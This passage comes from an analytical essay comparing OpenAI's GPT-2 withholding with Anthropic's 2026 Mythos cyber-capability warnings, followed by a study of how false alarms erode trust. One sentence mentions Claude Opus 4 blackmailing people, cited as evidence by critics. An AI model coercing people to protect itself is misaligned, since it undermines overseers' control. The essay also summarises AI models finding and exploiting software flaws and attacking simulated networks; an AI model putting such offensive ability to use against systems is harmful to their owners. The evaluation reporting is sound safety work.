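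By then other groups had built models similar to the full GPT-2. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter version online. The AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example and held back their largest models.

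### The argument over GPT-2

In 2019, many academic researchers thought OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, questioned the "fanfare" in an interview with MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, but it wanted recruits, and its announcement ended by saying it was hiring.

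OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommend staged release. It also describes a failure of the method in 2022, when Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

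OpenAI has since moved closer to the critics' view. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which it published in 2025, says that the company treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, said that this expectation had played no part in the decision. He argued that OpenAI had released the model step by step and learned from each step, exactly as it now claims to do with new models. He suspected that the company was rewriting the history to make caution look alarmist, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

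Brundage is probably right about the motives in 2019, since he was there and the announcement mentions spam and fake news, not a sudden jump to powerful AI. He makes the plan sound a little tidier than it was, because OpenAI didn't announce the stages until May. His suspicion about the company's later motives is harder to check, but a lab that wants to release models faster benefits if people remember GPT-2 as a silly scare.

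Sam Altman went further in April 2026, writing in *Our principles* of the decision to withhold GPT-2: "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry." He still credited the decision with leading OpenAI to its current approach of releasing models gradually. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz thinks it would be dangerous to conclude only that OpenAI looked silly, without working out why the decision was a mistake.

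### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Exploiting a vulnerability means turning a software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

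The company predicted that other developers' models would soon have similar abilities, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It gave Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before similar models appeared. It later added about 150 more organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

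Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it wanted everyone to be able to use models of the same class once it had built better safeguards. "Too dangerous to release" is therefore an incomplete summary of this announcement too.

Critics again suspected a stunt, and restricting access does tend to make a product look valuable. In a BBC article, Thomas Germain complained that Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate, or how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't there. The complaint was fair, because somebody has to check every reported flaw. A tool that reports 10,000 flaws could create more work than it saves if 9,900 of them are imaginary.

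Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, called the Mythos announcement "fear-based marketing". According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then sells selected customers a $100 million shelter, though he allowed that some of the safety concerns were real. The comparison was initially wrong about the money, because Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million of free use. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and $125 per million output tokens. By June, OpenAI was also giving only vetted users unrestricted access to its best hacking models.

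Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, had no such stake. He called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also thought Anthropic's data looked suspicious, and objected that the company was asking people to trust it without giving details.

### Whether Mythos was as capable as Anthropic said

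The most useful independent test came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of exercise. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos succeeded on 73% of them. The second was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, and did so in three out of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

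The simulated company was an easy target because nobody was defending it and Mythos wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Mythos also got stuck on a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos, which the institute tested a month later, completed the first simulation in six out of ten attempts and the second in three.

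These results count against Schneier's claim, although they measured attacks more than the ability to find flaws in code. Mythos was a real advance, but Anthropic's lead over other labs was small. In February, the institute estimated that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace.

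#### How many of the flaws were real

Anthropic answered the BBC's question on 22 May, reporting that Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human experts, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and the rest to be false positives, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were serious.

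Some partners also had good results. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

In September, Garrity (2026) published a less flattering count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, based on Anthropic's public list of the flaws it had handled. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Only 2,736 of 26,153 findings had reached the list, and Anthropic had marked 202 of those as fixed and withdrawn 245. Among the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Elsewhere, Anthropic said that developers had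 fixed 421 flaws, about twice as many as the list showed.

Garrity thinks that having more withdrawn findings than fixed ones casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that over 90% are real. That may be a little harsh, since rejections should come in first. A maintainer can reject a mistaken report in an afternoon, but fixing a real flaw often takes weeks. Another 2,096 findings were still with maintainers and could yet be fixed or withdrawn. His figures on severity are more damaging, because Anthropic had advertised "high-severity" vulnerabilities from the start. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had a similar experience on a small scale. He received five findings from Mythos, and one turned out to be a vulnerability.

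#### The attack on HAWK

In July Mythos produced a result that was easier to verify. HAWK was a method for producing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers and was a candidate to become an American standard. Experts had been examining it for two years. Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

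Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking it. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to a September 2026 article on PostQuantum.com. Because they had an interest in defending their work, their withdrawal is better evidence of what Mythos could do than anything Anthropic wrote about it.

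### How access widened

Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos. Eighteen days later it released one, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that passed risky questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model.

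| Date in 2026 | Anyone | Approved organisations only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | No model of this class | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Fable 5, with filters | Mythos 5 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |

The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, compared with almost nine months for the full GPT-2. Anthropic may have made quick progress on its filters, which it tested internally and with outsiders. It said it had made them "deliberately more conservative", so they would also block some harmless questions. But the short gap between the May statement and the June release suggests that either the statement was too pessimistic or the release was hasty. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so the company had a good commercial reason not to wait.

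Anthropic had to pull Fable and Mythos for a time because of government directives (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 still went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme for security professionals, with three levels of access. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), any organisation doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. It cost $8 per million input tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

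### Whether the harm occurred

Anthropic's prediction that the ability would spread came true within months. In October, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the plan was to distribute a fix before announcing the flaws, but it failed when the fix came out more than six hours early.

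The expected surge in disclosed flaws also came. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number researchers and companies had publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in one monthly update, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with the flaws that Mythos had found. These figures mostly measure how much work defenders have, though. Once a flaw is disclosed, somebody can fix it, and it does damage only if an attacker exploits it before then.

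Evidence of actual damage is more mixed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, report an unusual number of serious incidents in October and blame AI for finding flaws and helping hackers use them. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, so they were probably inclined to expect trouble. In late November hackers hit several American government agencies. Slashdot's *More Cyberattacks. But Will They Force Us To Better Secure Our Systems?* (2026) relays a report of a data breach on the Air Force's main cloud platform, but hackers were attacking government agencies long before Mythos.

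The most visible disruption may have come from the repairs. Over six days in November, Microsoft's email service failed, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every flight in the United States, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying the country was "not under systemic attack". Parekh writes that every organisation affected denied that it had been hacked, and that most blamed a failed upgrade or fix. They might prefer that explanation to admitting a break-in, but if it is true, some of the harm came from rushing to prevent break-ins.

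*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some security experts argued in September that established controls could largely contain the threat. This doesn't really contradict Anthropic, which recommended similar measures in May, such as installing updates faster and requiring more than a password to log in.

### Scoring the two warnings

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos |
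| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the capability real? | Yes, but unreliable | Yes, although Claude overrated many of the flaws |
| Did the harm occur? | Not noticeably | Partly: the ability spread and disruption followed, but how much of it AI attackers caused is unclear |
| Did the precaution help? | Probably not much | Yes for large partners, less for volunteers |

Anthropic's precaution with Mythos was to give defenders a head start, and how much this helped depended on how quickly they could use it. Mozilla, which has paid staff, fixed hundreds of flaws. But volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The PHP flaws were still there in October, six months after the project began. The head start may also have been less exclusive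 than Anthropic intended. FeedBagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* carries a headline about unauthorised users getting into the model.

### Why a prevented harm looks like a false alarm

When a precaution prevents all the harm, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. People who see nothing happen can't tell from that alone whether the danger was imaginary or somebody dealt with it.

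The best-known example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned that banks, power grids and hospitals could fail when the date changed. The Commerce Department estimated that companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs in the United States alone. The date changed with only minor problems, and many people decided that the warnings had been hype.

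The US Senate committee that monitored the repairs called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*. The economist John Quiggin disagreed in *The Y2K Scare* (2005). He pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems. This is a good kind of evidence because it compares people who took the precaution with people who didn't. He also argued that it would often have been cheaper to wait for systems to fail and then fix them.

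The comparison is imperfect, however, because countries that spent little often relied less on computers and could use software that its makers had already repaired for American customers. Some bugs also slipped through and did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, got the ages of pregnant women wrong, so more than 150 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The repairs to critical systems were probably worthwhile, but much of the other spending probably wasn't. People still argue about this, even though the warning came with an exact date and was tested worldwide.

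GPT-2 allows a similar comparison because OpenAI ended the precaution in November 2019 and let anyone download the full model. If its caution had been preventing a wave of propaganda, the wave should have come then, and Altman wouldn't now be calling the worry misplaced. So GPT-2 was probably a false alarm rather than a prevented harm. The broader worry about machine-written spam has held up better. In its May report on Mythos, Anthropic noted that open-source maintainers were facing a deluge of low-quality AI-written bug reports, though these came from much better models than GPT-2.

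HAWK is the opposite case. Nobody had started using it, so nobody lost anything, but the attack shows that the danger was real. The flaws that Mythos found in existing software are similar in that an expert can confirm that a repaired flaw existed. But the expert can't confirm that an attacker would have found it. No one had reported the flaw in FFmpeg for 16 years, and without AI it might have gone unnoticed for another 16, in which case fixing it prevented no harm. The flaw became less likely to stay unnoticed once other labs had models that could look for the same flaws.

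## How listeners should and do discount repeated warnings

It may be reasonable for someone who remembers that GPT-2 did little harm to believe the next warning from an AI lab less, because a failed warning is evidence about its source. But people also stop responding to signals they hear too often, which psychologists call habituation, and they may ignore a warning because they resent being frightened. All three reactions look like fatigue, but only the first depends on how accurate the warnings were.

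### Counting false alarms

The standard terms come from signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets developed in the 1960s. Besides false alarms, there are hits (warnings followed by the harm) and misses (harms nobody warned of). Suppose a watchman guards a village for 1,000 nights, and wolves come on ten of them.

| | Wolf | No wolf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watchman gives a warning | 8 hits | 32 false alarms |
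| Watchman stays silent | 2 misses | 958 quiet nights |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false, here 32 out of 40, or 80%. The watchman caught eight wolves out of ten and raised a false alarm on only 3% of the nights without one, but a villager who got out of bed for all 40 warnings might still call him useless. He could lower the ratio by waiting until he was sure, but he would then miss more wolves.

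Failing to warn damages trust too. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in the science magazine Nautilus, people spent points on protection against extreme seasons. People who often got false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer trusted the all-clear. A lab that kept quiet to protect its credibility could therefore lose it anyway if something went wrong.

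Nobody can fill in the watchman's table for AI catastrophe yet, but a listener can still work out how much each year without a catastrophe should count against the warnings.

### What a quiet year should do to belief

Suppose a listener can't decide between two forecasters. One says there is an 80% chance that AI will cause a disaster within a year, and the other says there is no chance at all. The listener gives them even odds. If the year passes quietly, Bayes' rule compares how likely each forecaster thought that was, which is 20% for the first and 100% for the second:

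credence in the alarming forecast = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

Now suppose the alarming forecast is a 10% chance of disaster over ten years, with one percentage point of the risk in each year. Under this forecast, three years without a disaster are 97% likely. After three such years, the listener's credence in the forecast is 0.97 ÷ 1.97, or 49%.

| Chance of disaster, according to the forecaster | Credence after 1 quiet year | After 3 | After 10 |
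| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% within a year, renewed every year | 17% | 0.8% | Almost nil |
| 80% over ten years, spread evenly | 48% | 43% | 17% |
| 10% over ten years, spread evenly | 50% | 49% | 47% |

Quiet years quickly discredit a confident warning with a near date, but they are only weak evidence against a modest long-range one. Hubinger's estimate, a little above 10% within the decade, is close to the bottom row. Kokotajlo's estimate of about 80% would belong in the top row only if he had said that the disaster would come within a year. If the risk is concentrated late in the decade, early quiet years are even weaker evidence than the table suggests.

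How much listeners should discount warnings also depends on what counts as a separate warning. An executive who repeats the same ten-year forecast in twenty interviews has made one forecast, so if the decade passes quietly, the listener should count one failure. Woods (2022), in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, imagines a boy who keeps announcing a 5% chance of a wolf to villagers who hear only "wolf". They stop coming, and the wolf eats them. A reader replied that the boy could be reporting a constant risk, which the villagers have misunderstood, or sounding the alarm whenever he thinks it 5% likely that a wolf is in the village. In the second case, the reader said, he resembles a car alarm, which most people sensibly ignore. Hubinger's estimate describes a constant risk, whereas a lab that called every new model too dangerous to release would be closer to the car alarm.

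### Why critics call long-range warnings unfalsifiable

If ten uneventful years lower credence in a forecast by only three points, the forecast is very hard to prove wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They object that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", though they don't expect anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They compare suspecting that today's friendly chatbots hide murderous motives to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

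A theory isn't flawed just because it takes a long time to refute. A homeowner whose house hasn't burned down in three years has learned very little about whether the insurer estimated the risk correctly. It is a much more serious problem if a theory fits whatever happens. Under Bayes' rule, if a model's bad behaviour makes a theory more likely, good behaviour must make it less likely, at least slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail by Claude Opus 4 as support for their theory, so they should accept that millions of harmless conversations count somewhat against it. They may not count much, since training a chatbot to seem friendly would produce many of those conversations whether or not the theory is true.

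Listeners can also judge long-range forecasters on their shorter-range predictions. Anthropic predicted that other labs would soon match Mythos at hacking, and they did within months. That should make listeners trust the company's judgement about hacking more, but it should probably have less effect on their trust in its views on extinction.

### The argument from models that turned out safe

Sceptics also argue, more concretely, that people raised the alarm about earlier models and those models were fine. Scott Alexander describes a version of this argument in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Safety advocates worried about models trained with 10²³ computing operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵, and nothing terrible happened, so they must be oversensitive. Alexander compares this to a patient taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns against 100 milligrams, then 250, then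 500, but the patient takes each dose and is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

Suppose the patient gives even odds to two theories. One is that the drug is safe at all of these doses. The other is that it becomes lethal at some threshold between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, with every threshold in that range equally likely.

| Next dose | Credence that the drug becomes lethal by 1,000 mg | Chance that this dose kills |
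| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 mg | 50% | 5% |
| 250 mg | 47% | 8% |
| 500 mg | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 mg | 33% | 33% |

After three false alarms, the patient should have less confidence in the doctor's theory but be more than six times as worried about the next dose. The early doses did no harm, so any danger must lie at higher doses. The risk would also rise if the doses went up in equal steps, though more slowly.

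This works only if danger grows with the dose. Alexander contrasts it with the case of an imaginary pundit, Penny Panic, who predicts before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. Nothing makes that more likely from one election to the next, so listeners should trust her less each time her prediction fails. Their trust should fall quickly if she put the chance at 98% and slowly if she put it at 2%.

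Whether AI is more like the drug or the elections depends on the harm. For hacking, the comparison with the drug is well supported. The AI Security Institute's tests showed models improving quickly, so the safety of the 2024 models is weak evidence about the safety of the 2026 ones. Nobody has a comparable scale for extinction. A sceptic can accept that models are growing more capable and still reasonably doubt that each one brings extinction closer. But the sceptic should then argue for that doubt directly, because the record of harmless models isn't enough to establish it.

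### Acting on a warning that is probably wrong

Forecasters often use the rule that a precaution is worth taking if the probability of harm is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If a $1 precaution would prevent a $100 loss, the threshold is 1%.

Suppose each precaution costs 1, the harm it prevents costs 100, and the probability of harm after an alarm is 2%. Out of 100 such alarms, 98 will be false and two will be followed by harm. Acting on every alarm costs 100, while ignoring them all costs 200, so acting is still better despite the false alarms. This assumes that the precaution always works. If it worked only half the time, acting on every alarm would prevent losses of 100, the same as its cost.

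In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) calculate when the boy in Aesop's fable should raise the alarm. Answering it costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 at $10 an hour. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore call them whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even though as many as 90% of his alarms might then be false. The villagers in the story stopped responding when about two thirds had been false, which would have been too soon if the boy had been honest.

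The probability in the rule is the listener's own, after allowing for doubts about the source. If a listener thinks a forecaster who says 2% and one who says zero are equally likely to be right, the combined estimate is 1%, which is at the threshold. Three quiet trials then lower it to 0.97%, and acting is no longer justified. A tiny loss of trust can therefore change a decision, but only one that was already close. The decision also depends on the cost of acting. Testing a model costs much less than pausing its development, so the same listener could sensibly support tests and oppose a pause.

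The rule gives odd results for extinction, because the loss is so large that the threshold falls almost to zero. Anyone could then demand expensive precautions by describing a big enough disaster. Listeners can best protect themselves by judging the probability strictly and asking how likely the speaker would be to give the same warning if the danger were imaginary.

#### Whether to hold back or give the odds

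Real listeners don't follow the rule closely. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. They had judged the alarms' reliability fairly well but used the information badly. If 25 alarms in 100 are true and someone answers 25 at random, they will catch only about six of the true ones.

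A forecaster who knows this might decide to warn less often. Roulston and Smith worked out what happens if the share of people who obey equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. In their simplest case, every probability of harm is equally common and precautions cost almost nothing. A forecaster who starts to warn at 10% then prevents about a tenth of the losses, because so few people obey. The best threshold is about 58%, which prevents 38% of the losses.

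This seems to support people who think AI researchers should save their credibility for a danger they are sure of. But Roulston and Smith also modelled harms for which confident forecasts are rare and listeners are very intolerant of false alarms. Those harms are closer to AI catastrophe, and for them a higher threshold for warning reduced costs by less than 5%, because the forecaster would hardly ever be sure enough to warn anyone.

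Another solution is to state the probability and let listeners decide. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this with students who played 100 rounds of a game for money. In each round, a player could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Some players saw the probability of the loss, and others saw only advice on whether to pay. When protection cost 75 tokens and was worth buying, players who saw the probability bought it 88% of the time, compared with 62% for players who saw only advice. False alarms made both groups less likely to respond later, but the effect was larger for players who saw only advice. Explaining how the advice was calculated didn't help much.

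Hubinger's "above 10%" should therefore lose less credibility after a decade without catastrophe than a flat statement that AI will kill everyone. Woods's villagers may be a slightly too pessimistic picture of how people handle probabilities. But the students had the advantage of seeing a result after each of 100 rounds, and nobody can get that kind of practice with human extinction.

### Why a good record can mislead

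The discussion so far has assumed that the forecaster is honest, though possibly wrong. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) drops that assumption and studies a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives and can judge them only from what the speaker does. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. This gives a dishonest speaker a reason to be accurate until there is a chance to profit from being believed.

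Suppose a lab's credibility is worth $100 million a year for the next ten years, or $1 billion in total, ignoring interest. If the lab exaggerated a small risk to gain $50 million and people found out, it could lose far more than it gained. But if an exaggeration during a share sale brought in an extra $3 billion, which is less than 4% of what Anthropic raised in November, the lab would come out ahead even if nobody believed it again. So a lab's record of accuracy in small matters is weaker evidence that it is being accurate when the stakes are unusually high. This calculation doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated, and it leaves out the risk of being sued, which is also highest during a share sale.

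Companies have a record of promises as well as predictions. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, analyse players who announce what they will do before they act. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, listeners had reason to give less weight to its next commitment, even though no forecast of harm had failed.

### Habituation and resentment

Listeners who judge a source by its record should respond less to one that has been wrong and keep trusting one that has been right. Habituation dulls their response to a repeated signal whether or not it is accurate. People stop noticing a ticking clock even if it keeps good time, and nurses in intensive care can become slower to respond when alarms sound all day. In principle, a run of accurate warnings would easily distinguish habituation from a judgment about the source's record, because it should restore trust in the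 source but would make habituation worse.

*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) is the classic psychological study of false alarms. Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, told people to expect a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. According to Nautilus, he found that each false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy. He also designed an experiment to separate fear from protective behaviour. The distinction matters because someone can lose the fear and still take precautions, or stay frightened and do nothing.

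In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington state, the siren that warns of a dam failure went off by mistake eight times in four years. After each alarm the mayor drove to the evacuation site, and nobody came. Collienne Becker, a resident who thought she was going to die the first time, told Nautilus that she would still feel a "rush of panic" but would wait to find out whether the alarm was real. She has not got used to the siren, and leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the weekly test. But she no longer trusts it, which is reasonable after eight false alarms, even if waiting could kill her.

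Explaining a false alarm can sometimes repair the damage it does. Mackie (2023) advises in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. Repeated false alarms are harder to recover from. AI companies have explained themselves badly by this standard. OpenAI and its former policy head still disagree about why the company withheld GPT-2, so the public has no agreed account of what went wrong.

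Listeners may also discount a warning out of resentment, even if they don't think it is false. In *The Boy Who Cried AI*, a response to Coxon's resignation, Hendershott (2026) says people have learned that "every shepherd boy seems to have an angle". She mentions the pandemic, cryptocurrency and the floods she says Al Gore promised, which have yet to reach her century-old house by the ocean. Yet she accepts that the people warning about AI "may be right about the danger". A better forecasting record would probably not win over a listener like her, since she objects to how the warnings have been used, by the media and politicians among others. It might help more if the speaker clearly had nothing to gain.

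### One speaker's exaggeration, everyone's credibility

Hendershott should infer almost nothing about AI from Al Gore's record, because Coxon and Hubinger didn't make his predictions. She judges everyone who predicts disaster as one group. Listeners may do the same on a smaller scale if they don't distinguish between labs, campaigners and academics. Critics already tend to do this, for example when they treat a nonprofit's open letter as corporate messaging.

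The earlier forecasts show how much credibility a forecaster can lose when listeners lump her together with others. Suppose a campaigner says there is an 80% chance of disaster within a year, while an academic says 10% over ten years, and a listener starts with 50% credence in each. After a quiet year, a listener who judges them separately has 17% credence in the campaigner and still almost 50% in the academic. If the listener instead assumes they are either both right or both wrong, credence in both falls to about 17%, and the academic loses two thirds of her credibility because of a forecast she didn't make and may have thought ridiculous.

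Shared credibility also encourages exaggeration, for the same reason that a shared fishery encourages overfishing. Suppose ten speakers share a reputation equally, and one of them can gain publicity worth 5 by making a claim that will do 20 in damage to the group when it fails. The speaker bears only 2 of that damage and so gains 3 overall, while the group as a whole loses 15. A frontier lab may have even less reason to avoid exaggerating if it can sell its models to people who no longer believe its warnings.

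Listeners have some reason to judge people who worry about AI as a group. Many of them rely on the same arguments, and some have worked together, so if one is badly wrong, the others may have made the same mistake. But listeners are wrong to assume that they all made the same forecast. Speakers can also differ in ways that are visible before anyone knows who was right. Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, looked for such clues in 31 old health scares about technologies including fluoridation, DDT and birth control pills, comparing where each alarm started, its main backers' biases and how the media covered it. *True Warnings and False Alarms* explains that he chose scares from 1948 to 1971 because time had made many of them easier to judge.

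People who warn about AI could help listeners tell them apart by giving their own probability and date and saying whose forecasts they reject. Campaigners may be reluctant to criticise an ally who is getting attention for the cause. But a careful academic who stays silent about a wild forecast will probably lose some credibility when it fails.

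## What false alarms did to later warnings about weather, earthquakes and disease

The dam siren in Carnation had an unusually bad record. Researchers studying ordinary false alarms have mostly looked at weather warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and everyone soon learns which ones were right. For a long time most of these researchers doubted that the cry-wolf effect was real. Several have since found evidence of it, but the effect usually looks modest, and they disagree about how it works.

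### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service issues a tornado warning when its forecasters think a tornado is about to form or has already touched down, and people in the area should take shelter at once. About three quarters of these warnings are false alarms. The share varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people respond less where false alarms are more common.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for the tornadoes' strength, how much notice people had and other factors. They estimated that when the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between a typical area and a fairly bad one), tornadoes would cause 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

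This result doesn't depend on what people say they would do, which is a big advantage. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning. Forecasters may give more false alarms where storms are hard to predict, and those storms could be deadlier for some other reason.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to measuring behaviour. They telephoned people within a month of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done, completing 804 interviews with a response rate of 11%. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have done anything. The study's estimate implies that if 80% of people in one county would act, about 77% would do so in a county whose ratio was ten percentage points higher. The effect on sheltering was larger. Among people who would either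 shelter or do nothing, the same ten-point increase would reduce the share who sheltered from 80% to about 71%.

These people didn't seem to know how many false alarms they had experienced. When they rated the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, 65% chose 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. Those who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act than the others.

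If people barely notice false alarms, it is unclear why false alarms would make them less likely to act on warnings. Perhaps people learn from experience without keeping count, as someone might give up on an unreliable bus without knowing how often it is late. Or some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Everyone in a county has the same official false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews amount to a comparison of 17 places, which included rural Mississippi and the Bronx. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

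They also asked people what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as one about a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them thought forecasters had lied. So two people could hear the same failed warning and draw quite different conclusions about whoever issued it.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found a clearer role for perceptions. In a large regional survey, people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust. Comparing the answers with official records showed that people's impressions partly reflected real errors.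 The study fills the gap in Trainor's results, but only for what people say they would do.

#### A survey that points the other way

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found almost the opposite. In summer 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states, where tornadoes kill the most Americans. The official false alarm ratio in a person's county didn't predict whether that person reported taking action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting. When the perceived ratio was ten points higher, the odds of acting were about 8% higher, enough to raise the share who acted from 50% to 52%.

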